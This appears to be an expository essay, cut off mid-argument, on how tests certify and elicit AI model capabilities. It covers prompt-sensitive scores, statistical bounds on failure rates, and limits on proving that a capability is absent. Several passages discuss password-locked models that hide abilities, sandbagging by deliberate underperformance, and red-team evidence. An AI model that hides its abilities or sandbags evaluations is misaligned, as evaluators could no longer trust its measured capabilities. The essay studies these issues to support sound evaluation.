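# Certifying an AI model's capabilities and eliciting those a test's author did not anticipate

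## What it means to certify a capability and to elicit one

Capability evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model to find out what it can do. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text. They take a written input called a prompt and produce text in reply. A single model may write software, translate, and give laboratory advice. Developers don't program these abilities individually, so even they have to test the model to learn what it can do. They use the results to decide which models to release and with which safeguards, and regulators are increasingly interested in the results too.

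Testers usually use a fixed benchmark, a test whose author sets the tasks, scoring rule and running conditions before anyone runs the model. They can use it to *certify* a capability, which means supporting a stated claim about the model's ability with test evidence and a known margin of error. They also want to *elicit* capabilities, which means drawing out abilities the model has but does not show under default testing. The two are easy to confuse because they often use the same tasks and scoring script.

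Suppose a tester gives a model 200 coding problems, each with a one-line instruction, and it solves 80 of them, or 40%. A colleague then rewrites the prompt to ask the model to plan first and to check its code against the sample cases before giving a final answer. The same model now solves 140, or 70%.

If the 200 problems are a random draw from a larger pool, the first run supports the claim that the model, given that one-line instruction, solves between 33% and 47% of the pool (the usual 95% margin). That is a good certificate, and the second run does not refute it. The second run does refute the claim that the model *can* solve only 40%, which people often infer from the first result. It doesn't establish 70% as the limit either, since a third prompt might reach 80%. If the colleague tried thirty prompts on the same 200 problems and kept the best, some of the gain may be luck, and certifying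 the new figure would take fresh problems.

Under-elicitation is testing that measures a model's ability as lower than it is. For example, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 at first scored below chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. According to *GPT 3*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, better prompting can raise the score above 70%. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites a similar finding from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On some tasks where a model acts over many steps, the elicitation method affected the results much more than the model version did.

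### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

If one model can score both 40% and 70% on the same problems, it is fair to ask what "its ability" refers to. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) noticed that the field talked about capabilities constantly but had hardly examined the notion.

A capability claim is about a task family, the full set of tasks of which the benchmark's 200 problems are only a few. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar tasks, rather than as the property of a benchmark's name. It treats a single failed problem as an observation and not yet a diagnosis, because ambiguous wording, an unlucky run or a script that misread the answer could each have caused the failure.

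The most useful definitions for testers come from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, who offer them as an informal account. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt. In symbols, let $s(p)$ be the model's average score over the task family when the tester uses prompt $p$, let $\tau$ be the score that counts as good enough, and let $R$ be the set of reasonable prompts. Then

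$$\text{exhibits under } p:\; s(p) \ge \tau \qquad\qquad \text{possesses}:\; s(p) \ge \tau \text{ for at least one } p \in R.$$

With $\tau$ at 60%, the model in the example possesses the coding ability and does not exhibit it under the one-line instruction.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability differently. It averages over prompts as well as tasks, and counts a capability as present only if that average clears a baseline and still does so after small changes in wording. Suppose one prompt in ten brings out 70% and the other nine bring out 40%. The average is 43%, so with a baseline of 60% the capability is absent under this definition but present under Greenblatt's. The disagreement is partly verbal, since the paper uses "latent" for capabilities that prompting or steering can bring out. But the choice of definition still matters, because a company that wants to know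 what ordinary customers will get should look at the average, while anyone worried about a single determined misuser should look at the best prompt.

Greenblatt and colleagues explain what makes a prompt "reasonable" with the task of translating single words from French to English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because it effectively provides the capability under test. Any system that can look up a string could pass with the dictionary, so a pass would be evidence that the model can look up words, not that it knows French.

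Harding and Sharadin give a starker example, in which a model is told to answer 57 to every question and is then asked for 23 + 34. Its answer is correct but is no evidence that it can add. They propose counting only outputs that are best explained as attempts at the task, and checking for this by varying the question. If 23 is changed to 24, a model that is adding should change its answer. If the question is reworded with the same numbers, its answer should stay the same. The model told to answer 57 fails the first test because it still answers 57.

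Some prompts fall between a bare instruction and a full dictionary, such as a hint, a programming library's manual, or three worked solutions to other problems, and people could disagree about whether they elicit a skill or supply it. A tester can check by giving the same prompt to a weaker model that plainly lacks the skill. If its score jumps too, the prompt is probably supplying the skill. If real users will have the dictionary, the tester can certify the model and dictionary together, as long as the claim is worded that way.

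A capability is *hidden* from testers if the model has it but they do not know a prompt that brings it out. An outside auditor may therefore miss a capability that the developer already knows how to elicit. Hidden capabilities can occur naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, so a tester who wrote that way would have underestimated what those models could do. Greenblatt and colleagues also hid capabilities deliberately by building password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

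Greenblatt and colleagues' definition covers only prompts and leaves out what a user could get by fine-tuning, which means training the model further, often on a modest number of examples. They acknowledge this omission, which is serious for a model whose weights (the numbers that training sets) anyone can download. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why it matters whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one. An existing ability may need very little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources could do it, while teaching a new one takes more. Yet models in the two cases can have identical scores before fine-tuning, and it may not be possible to tell them apart from behaviour alone.

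In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) base the distinction on what a model can practically produce within a budget, meaning finite limits on sampling, search and training. They call this set of behaviours the model's accessible support. Training that makes behaviour within the set more frequent elicits a capability, and training that enlarges the set creates one. The budget matters because a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so asking whether it could ever produce a given answer is close to useless. On this view, a claim that a model has an ability is incomplete without a stated budget.

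### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its *propensities*, which are what it tends to do. A model that refuses every request for malicious code will score zero on a test of writing such code because of its propensity to refuse, whether or not it is able to write the code.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. The standard model of a test item, borrowed from the psychology of exams, makes the chance of success rise with ability:

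$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta$ is the ability, $b$ the difficulty of the item and $a$ the steepness of the curve. More ability never hurts. A propensity can hurt in both directions, so they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

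Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ mark the lower and upper edges of the range that suits the item, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500, with expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the certain $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. Only a model with a moderate appetite for risk makes the best choice, the 50% chance of $30.

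Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made their questions easy so that a lack of ability would not distort their measurements of such tendencies. Capability testers have the reverse problem, since a model's tendencies can hide its ability. In the coding example, part of the low first score may have come from a tendency to answer at once without checking the code. The better prompt changed what the model tended to do and so revealed more of its ability.

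Both quantities matter for decisions about risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) credits a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues with separating tests of dangerous capabilities from tests of the tendency to use them harmfully. It adds that a demonstrated ability is, by itself, little evidence of when a system will attempt the task.

### Why presence is easier to show than absence

Under the definition of possession, a tester can show that a model has an ability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but to show that the model lacks it, the tester would have to establish that *every* reasonable prompt fails, and nobody can try them all.

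Software engineers met this problem long ago. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all $2^{54}$ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treats the multiplier as a black box can therefore only test a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Programmers still repeat his conclusion that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The software writer Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that there are exceptions, such as a function with a finite set of inputs, which can be proved correct by trying every one. This exception doesn't help with a language model, because it has too many possible prompts to try them all.

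Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence also applies to abilities, except that one right answer seldom proves an ability, whereas one wrong result proves a bug. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks each piece of text at random. It could produce a correct answer by chance, but nobody would credit it with the skill. Showing that an ability is present therefore takes a decent run of successes, a sound scoring rule and some reason to think that the model had not memorised the answers, though a single instance of some harmful outputs may be enough to cause concern. A tester can usually check these conditions, but nobody can search through all prompts to show that an ability is absent.

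The other difference is that Dijkstra's solution is much harder to apply to a language model. He proposed to stop treating the program as a black box and to write it so that its structure would help prove it correct, but training doesn't optimize a model's billions of weights to be readable.

Branwen applied the asymmetry to language models in a 2020 essay, arguing that the question is "whether any prompt works". The essay gives an example in which OpenAI under-elicited its own model. For translation from French, the ten-example prompt in the GPT-3 paper did worse than a bare template with the labels "French" and "English", apparently because the ten examples read like a story to continue.

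Much safety work still needs a claim that a capability is absent, or at least a ceiling on it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, however, holds that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The two positions are compatible because the upper bound depends on both the test result and a separate argument about how far the model could exceed it.

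Redwood Research gives an example of such an argument, in which 100 full-time contractors try and fail to get dangerous help from a model. The contractors outnumber the lone terrorists they represent and are probably more skilled, and both groups can read the same published methods, so the terrorists would probably fail too. These premises are open to dispute, so it helps to write them down. When the worry is the model's own behaviour, the developer must also argue that the model's score was not lowered by deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), an aversion to harmful tasks, or a habit of imitating what a human would do when the model could do better.

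*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

### Results the author did not anticipate

A result can go beyond what a test's author anticipated in three ways. The model may do a known task better than expected, as with the jump from 40% to 70%. It may do a known task in an unexpected way. Redwood Research mentions that AI agents on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. Or the model may do a task that nobody had listed. Branwen's essay records that Sharif Shameem discovered GPT-3 could write JSX, a kind of code for web pages, from plain descriptions such as five buttons with random colours and numbers. The code often worked, or needed only small fixes.

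Search at test time, which means letting the model make many attempts or work for longer, mostly raises scores on known tasks. It reveals what Li and Liu call tail behaviours, which are too rare to show in one attempt but common enough to appear in many. These may include unusual ways of solving a task, if the scoring rule accepts any valid answer. Search will not reveal that a model can do a task nobody listed, because someone has to specify what to search for.

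Fine-tuning needs a named task too. Training on human demonstrations steers a model towards the human method, and Redwood Research warns that the model may do worse with that method than with one suited to its own strengths. Reinforcement learning rewards good outcomes however the model reaches them, so the model can find unexpected methods. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one locked ability could unlock others, but a tester would learn of those only by testing for them. Fine-tuning by itself therefore does not reveal abilities at tasks the tester has not listed.

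Automated task discovery searches directly for tasks that a test's author did not list. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), a "scientist" model designs families of tasks for a second model and reports the surprising results. What this method can find depends on which tasks the scientist model can generate and how well the answers can be scored.

Watching for unplanned behaviour, during a test or in ordinary use, can reveal both unexpected ways of doing a task and tasks nobody listed. It may be the only one of these methods that does not require choosing a task for the purpose. But it is poor at measuring how often a model does something, because an observer who sees a behaviour once does not know how many times the model could have done it and did not. Certifying the capability therefore requires building a test for it afterwards.

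## What a finite set of test questions can prove

A capability test most easily supports a claim about the model's average failure rate on questions from one particular source. If a tester draws 300 questions at random from that source and the model answers all of them correctly, the result is evidence against higher failure rates. It doesn't show that the rate is zero, because a model that fails on one question in a thousand would still answer all 300 correctly about three times in four.

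If the true failure rate is $p$ and the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1% and $n$ at 300 this is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, so a model that fails 1% of the time would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To get the exact bound, set the chance equal to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

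$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an outcome never occurs in 300 independent random draws, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of draws approximates this limit. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives it as the upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial.

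The 95% means that a tester who always computes the bound this way will set it too low at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular model fails less than 1% of the time also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test. A tester who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put that probability close to 95%, but one with good reason to expect failures should put it lower.

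The usual textbook error bar is useless when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because its half-width, $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ for an observed score $\hat p$, is then zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show this happening on a 20-question benchmark of tool use. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson intervals (a better approximation for proportions) or simple Bayesian ones, both of which keep a sensible width at a perfect score.

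Ruling out rare failures takes many more test prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many for tests that try to provoke harmful replies, each of which counts as a failure. The last column of this table uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Clean draws needed to rule it out at 95% | Chance that such a model passes 520 prompts cleanly |
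|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most that anyone could feasibly run, and concludes that no fixed benchmark is enough for sufficiently rare harms and that developers need some other kind of evidence. This limit is an assumption about cost, so cheaper testing would raise it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when harmful outputs are rare, sampling often gives a lower bound of zero on their probability, so the tester can't tell a flawless model from one that fails very occasionally.

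Another way to weigh a clean record is to ask how far it shifts the odds between two hypotheses. Kaur compares a failure rate of $p$ with a rate half as high. After 520 clean prompts, the odds on the higher rate fall about fourteenfold if $p$ is 1%, but only to 0.77 times their previous value if $p$ is 0.1%, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur adds that in the 1% case the clean record is stronger evidence than a single observed failure would be. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the lower rate. On the separate question of whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, Kaur agrees that one reproduced failure is strong evidence, while a clean run is almost no evidence either way.

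The same arithmetic shows why a skilled attempt to break a model can provide more evidence than a long list of prompts. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One such campaign that fails provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts when $p$ is 0.1%. Those success rates are hypothetical, and a real tester would have to measure them, starting with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure works on them. Trials are also easy to overcount, because a hundred messages from an expert, each shaped by the last reply, make up a single trial.

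### Independence and the same distribution

Draws are independent if, given the overall failure rate, the result on one question doesn't help predict the result on another. Test authors often break this independence by writing variants of the same question. Suppose the 300 questions come from 30 templates with ten wordings each. If the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the tester has only 30 independent draws, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 9.5%.

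Real cases usually fall in between. Survey statisticians divide the number of questions by a design effect, $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of questions per group and $\rho$ is the correlation of results within a group. With ten wordings per template and a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 questions count as about 158 independent ones, which puts the bound near 1.9%. Kaur treats this as only a rough correction.

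Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much accounting for groups of related questions changes the standard error on real benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. DROP has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, and accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, making it as large as it would be with roughly 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which puts the same school maths problems into several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

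Miller's correction estimates the correlation from the scores themselves. If every score is perfect, the scores don't vary, so the corrected error bar is also zero. After a perfect run, the tester has to either estimate the correlation from other scores, such as those of an earlier model that made mistakes on the same test, or assume a cautious value.

Asking the same question again doesn't produce a new draw either. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four of the prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of bad prompts. But users receive responses, and the share of bad responses can't be calculated because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 were bad.

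The tester should also fix the number of draws in advance, because anyone who discards every run containing a failure will eventually get a run of 300 without one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat absence as a hypothesis test in which the tester tries to show that the model's success rate at a dangerous task is below a stated threshold. They derive exact tests for a fixed number of trials and a sequential procedure.

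"Same distribution" means that the questions a claim covers come from the source that the tester sampled. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns plain language into an engineering notation and that succeeded in all 604 test cases. The paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5% for cases from the same mixture of prompts and underlying models, but makes no such claim about arbitrary inputs.

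Kaur uses an example to argue that this restriction can't be dropped. Suppose a model fails only on questions in Portuguese, the test is almost entirely in English, and nearly all the users write in Portuguese. The model will probably pass the test, but it will fail nearly all its users. Nothing in the test data rules this out, so the tester needs a separate reason to think that the test questions are like the users' questions. Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble the messages of real attackers.

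Many benchmarks are sets of questions that someone wrote or collected, not random samples from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards agency, therefore separates two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy because a different selection of questions could have given a different score. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

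A model may have seen a published question during training, so its success on that question is a poor guide to how it will do on questions it hasn't seen. NIST's evaluation programme withholds its datasets from developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Good sampling also can't correct for a wrong answer key or for questions that differ from the task the test is meant to measure.

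The formula doesn't include the number of possible questions, so three hundred random draws give the same bound whether the source holds a million questions or too many to count. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026), in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, object that existing test sets hold only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. That fraction matters a great deal for a claim about every prompt, but not for a claim about an average supported by a random sample.

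### A capability as a function of responses

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, give a mathematical account of which claims a finite test can support. They begin with a task family $T$. Each task $t$ in the family consists of a source of questions and a judge that scores the answers. For a fixed model $f$, this produces a probability distribution over scores, $P^f_t$. They then define a capability as any function of those distributions:

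$$C_T(f) = \text{a function of } \{P^f_t : t \in T\}.$$

The function might return the failure rate on each task, the highest of those rates, or the number of inputs on which the model gives a wrong answer. These are different capabilities, and a test that is good enough for measuring the first may be useless for measuring the last.

Wu and colleagues' definition makes a capability a property of the model and the task family, regardless of the test used. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) had argued nearly the opposite in *Pseudointelligence*, that a claim about a model's intelligence is meaningful only relative to a stated evaluator, since a weak evaluator is easy to fool. A practical advantage of Wu and colleagues' definition is that one can ask whether a test's result is correct. The definition can also accommodate Greenblatt and colleagues' notion of possessing an ability. If the task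 family includes the task under every reasonable prompt, the best score under any of those prompts is a capability in Wu and colleagues' sense.

In this framework, a test consists of a rule for choosing questions and a rule for turning the scores into an estimate. The tester may use earlier answers to choose each question, but can't look inside the model or retrain it. The test succeeds if, for *every* model in some class, its estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for example, the estimate must be within five percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

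### Several environments at once

Wu and colleagues first consider a tester who wants to know the model's failure rate in each of $m$ environments, which are different distributions of questions. The environments might correspond to languages, subject areas or groups of users.

In Wu and colleagues' proof, the $m$ environments have nothing in common. Each contains a single question, and a separate fair coin flip decides whether the model fails on it with probability $\tfrac12 + 2\varepsilon$ or $\tfrac12 - 2\varepsilon$. These rates are $4\varepsilon$ apart, so an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the truth is enough to tell which one is correct. Telling them apart takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. Results from one environment don't help with another. At least one environment gets no more than $n/m$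 of the tester's $n$ queries on average, so $n$ has to be on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$. For 20 unrelated environments and a margin of five percentage points, that is $20 \times 400 = 8{,}000$ queries, up to a constant factor.

Wu and colleagues correctly remark that finding only the worst environment takes no fewer questions, although their coin-flip construction doesn't quite show it. If 20 fair coins decide which environments have the higher failure rate, at least one almost certainly will, so a tester could guess the worst rate without asking anything. The remark does hold when at most one environment has the higher rate, because the tester then has to check each environment properly to find out whether that exception exists. The same reasoning applies to a search for the one prompt, among many unrelated ones, that makes a model perform well.

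When environments overlap, as real ones usually do, a tester can use one set of questions for several of them. For example, users in group A might ask 80% of their questions about code and 20% about law, while users in group B do the reverse. The tester can draw half the test questions from each subject and reweight the results. To estimate the failure rate for group A, the tester counts each coding result 1.6 times (0.8 divided by 0.5) and each legal result 0.4 times, and swaps these weights for group B.

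Reweighting has a cost, because results with large weights make the estimate noisier. Wu and colleagues measure it with the χ²-divergence between an environment $p$ and the shared pool $q$, and then choose the pool that makes the worst divergence as small as possible. The result is the χ²-radius, $V$:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_z q(z)\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)} - 1\right)^2, \qquad V = \inf_q \max_{i} \chi^2(p_i\,\|\,q).$$

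Here $z$ runs over the possible questions, and $p(z)/q(z)$ is the weight. In the example, each weight is 0.6 above or below 1, so $V = 0.6^2 = 0.36$.

Their main positive result is that a tester can estimate all $m$ failure rates to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, using a number of queries on the order of

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The factor $1+V$ comes from the average squared weight, which equals $1 + \chi^2(p_i\,\|\,q)$ and limits the variance of the reweighted scores. The tester splits the results into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages, so that a few results with huge weights can't ruin the estimate. The logarithm sets the number of blocks. For the estimates to be right in all $m$ environments together, there must be enough blocks to keep the chance of error in each environment below $\delta/m$.

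If all the environments are identical, the pool can copy them, so every weight is 1 and $V = 0$. The logarithm of $m$ is then unnecessary too, since there is only one failure rate to estimate. If the environments are disjoint, the best pool gives each of them $1/m$ of the questions. A result counts $m$ times in its own environment and not at all in the others, so the average squared weight is $\tfrac1m \times m^2 = m$, and $V = m-1$. With 20 environments, the factor $1+V$ is therefore 1 when they are identical and 20 when they are disjoint, which agrees with the $m/\varepsilon^2$ of the coin-flip argument apart from the logarithm. In the example of code and law, $1+V$ is 1.36, compared with 2 for two groups with no questions in common.

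Overlap doesn't remove the logarithm in general. Wu and colleagues construct families in which $V$ is at most 1, however many environments there are, and any tester still needs on the order of $\log m/\varepsilon^2$ queries. They also show that the dependence on $V$ is unavoidable, but only for tests in which no environment gives very rare questions far more weight than the pool does. Without this condition, $V$ may make a problem look harder than it is. For example, an environment might differ from the pool only on a handful of questions, which make up 0.5% of the environment and about one part in eight million of the pool. Its χ²-divergence from the pool is then about 200, but those questions can change its failure rate by at most half a percentage point, so a tester who wanted a margin of five points could ignore them.

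A finite test can even cover infinitely many environments if they vary continuously. Two environments with close enough question distributions must give nearly the same failure rate, so the tester can evaluate a finite grid of them and use the result from the nearest grid point for the rest. Wu and colleagues apply this to strings of $k$ random bits, where the probability of a 1 may take any value between 0 and 1. The number of queries grows roughly with $\sqrt{k}$. None of these guarantees requires any assumption about how the model works, because they rely only on randomness in the choice of questions.

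### Correct on every input

For a skill like arithmetic, people often want to claim more than a low average failure rate. A calculator that gave the wrong sum for a few pairs of numbers would be defective even if nobody was likely to type them in. The relevant measure of capability is then the number of inputs the model gets wrong, which is ideally zero.

Wu and colleagues prove that testing alone can't establish such a claim, even for simple models. Suppose each input is a string of $n$ bits, so that there are $2^n$ inputs, and let $C(f)$ be the number of them on which the model $f$ fails. The tester may make $T$ queries and has to estimate $C(f)$ to within $M$ errors. They show that whenever

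$$T\,(2M+1) \le 2^{\,n-2},$$

no tester can do this with probability at least 2/3 for every model in the class. The class consists of all Boolean circuits (networks of simple logic gates) up to a certain size.

The proof uses a guessing game in which the inputs are numbered from 0 to $2^n - 1$ and a run of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs is picked at random. If a fair coin then lands heads, the model is correct on every input; if it lands tails, the model is wrong only on the chosen run. The tester knows the rules, but not where the run is or how the coin landed.

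Choosing each question in light of earlier answers doesn't help the tester, because every answer before the first failure is just "correct". The questions the tester would ask if every answer were correct therefore form a fixed list of at most $T$ inputs. A randomly placed run of $2M+1$ inputs touches this list with probability at most about $T(2M+1)/2^n$, which by assumption is no more than a quarter.

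The run thus misses the list with probability at least $\tfrac34$, and the tester then sees a perfect record whichever way the coin fell. The true number of errors is 0 if the coin fell heads and $2M+1$ if it fell tails. No estimate is within $M$ of both, so the tester's estimate is wrong for at least one side of the coin. The overall chance of error is therefore at least $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac38$, which is more than the permitted one third.

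Picking questions at random cannot bring the error rate below 3/8, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones, and each of those is wrong at least 3/8 of the time in this game. That rate is an average over the models in the game, so every strategy is wrong at least 3/8 of the time on at least one model.

We still have to show that the faulty model is simple enough to belong to the class. It needs only two comparisons, whether the input is at least $a$ and whether it is at most $b$, and a circuit can make them with a number of gates proportional to $n$. The proof uses a run of consecutive inputs because a scattered set of errors might need a much bigger circuit.

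Take 40-bit inputs and a tolerance of 1,000 errors. Forty bits are enough for two numbers below 1,048,576, so the task could be addition, and there are about 1.1 trillion pairs to add. The hidden run contains 2,001 pairs. A faulty program might add perfectly except when the first number is 700,000 and the second lies between 300,000 and 302,000. The condition becomes

$$T \le \frac{2^{38}}{2{,}001} \approx 137 \text{ million},$$

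so 137 million queries do not suffice.

If the tester drew the same 137 million queries at random and saw no failures, the rule of three would put the average failure rate below about 1 in 46 million. But that bound still allows about 24,000 failures among the 1.1 trillion pairs, so the data can't distinguish 0 errors from 2,001. Random testing would need about 1.6 billion queries to have a 95% chance of hitting the hidden run. That is feasible for a fast program with 40-bit inputs, and the theorem doesn't rule it out, but the requirement doubles with every extra bit. For 100-bit inputs, which hold only about a dozen characters of text, more than $10^{26}$ queries would still be too few at the same tolerance.

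### How much the impossibility result rules out

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that for every test, some model in the class defeats it, but it doesn't estimate how likely a real model is to be like that. Nobody trains a model to fail on 2,001 arbitrary sums, and an ordinary model's errors on addition may well follow a pattern, such as trouble with long numbers or repeated carrying. If so, a modest sample that includes plenty of such cases would find them. Wu and colleagues proved the result for Boolean circuits. They expect something similar to hold for neural networks but have not shown it.

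Some models behave differently on a tiny set of inputs. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models reverse Wu and colleagues' construction by failing on all but a tiny set of inputs. The same argument applies to them, so even millions of failures need not mean that the model lacks the ability. This may be too pessimistic for an ordinary model, but it is the right way to think about a model that someone has tampered with.

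Knowing something about the model can greatly change what a finite set of test questions can prove. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which return 1 if an odd number of the bits in some fixed subset of the input are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct rule uses bits 1 and 2, and the model wrongly uses bits 1, 2 and 3. The two give different answers exactly when bit 3 is 1, which is half of all inputs. Any two different parity functions also disagree on exactly half of all inputs. So if the tester knows that the model computes *some* parity function, each random question has an even chance of exposing a wrong one. A wrong parity function would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering twenty random questions correctly.

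Twenty questions are enough here, while 137 million were too few for the faulty adder, because a wrong parity function's errors are spread across all the possible questions and the adder's errors are confined to one small region. The number of models to consider is similar in both cases. With 40 bits, there are about 1.1 trillion parity functions and about as many places to put the hidden run of errors.

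But the tester has to know beforehand that the model is a parity function. Twenty correct answers can't show that, because a model could follow the right parity rule everywhere except on one hidden run of inputs. The tester has to get this knowledge from the model's code, a mathematical proof, or a well-supported theory of what training produces. No such theory for large language models comes close to supporting a claim about every input.

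Users can avoid the problem on tasks where somebody can check each answer as it arrives. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes systems that produce a verifiable certificate with each result. A user who can check a sum does not need a guarantee that the model gets all 1.1 trillion of them right. Such checks make individual answers trustworthy but do not establish what the model can do in general.

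All these results assume that the evaluator knows the whole task family before designing the test. Wu and colleagues state this assumption and leave other cases for future work. The assumption is strong even for familiar tasks. To compute the weights in the χ² method, an evaluator needs to know how likely each question is in each environment, but a company about to release a model can only guess what its users will ask.

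The assumption fails completely for an ability that nobody anticipated. When Sharif Shameem found that GPT-3 could write JSX from plain descriptions, that task was not on the lists testers had been using. If the pool contains no questions of some kind, then $q(z) = 0$ for those questions, the weight $p(z)/q(z)$ is undefined, and no number of results from the rest of the pool can provide a guarantee about them. Researchers can try to estimate how many behaviours remain undiscovered, but only with further assumptions. Wu and colleagues' bounds can cover a missing ability only if a tester adds questions about it to the pool, which requires someone to have thought of the task first.

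## How proxy tasks, answer keys and top scores limit a test

A test's author decides which task will stand in for the one that matters, which answers count as right, and how high a score can go. These decisions rest on guesses about what a capable model would do, and the guesses can be wrong.

### When failing a proxy rules out the real task

To find out whether a model can break into a hospital's network, testers use a proxy task, which is safer or simpler than the real one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Developers list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the developers take some action, such as not releasing it. If it fails, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

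That inference needs the proxy to be *necessary* for the dangerous task. Let $D$ mean that the model can do the dangerous task and $P$ that it can do the proxy. Then

$$\text{if } D \Rightarrow P, \text{ then } \neg P \Rightarrow \neg D.$$

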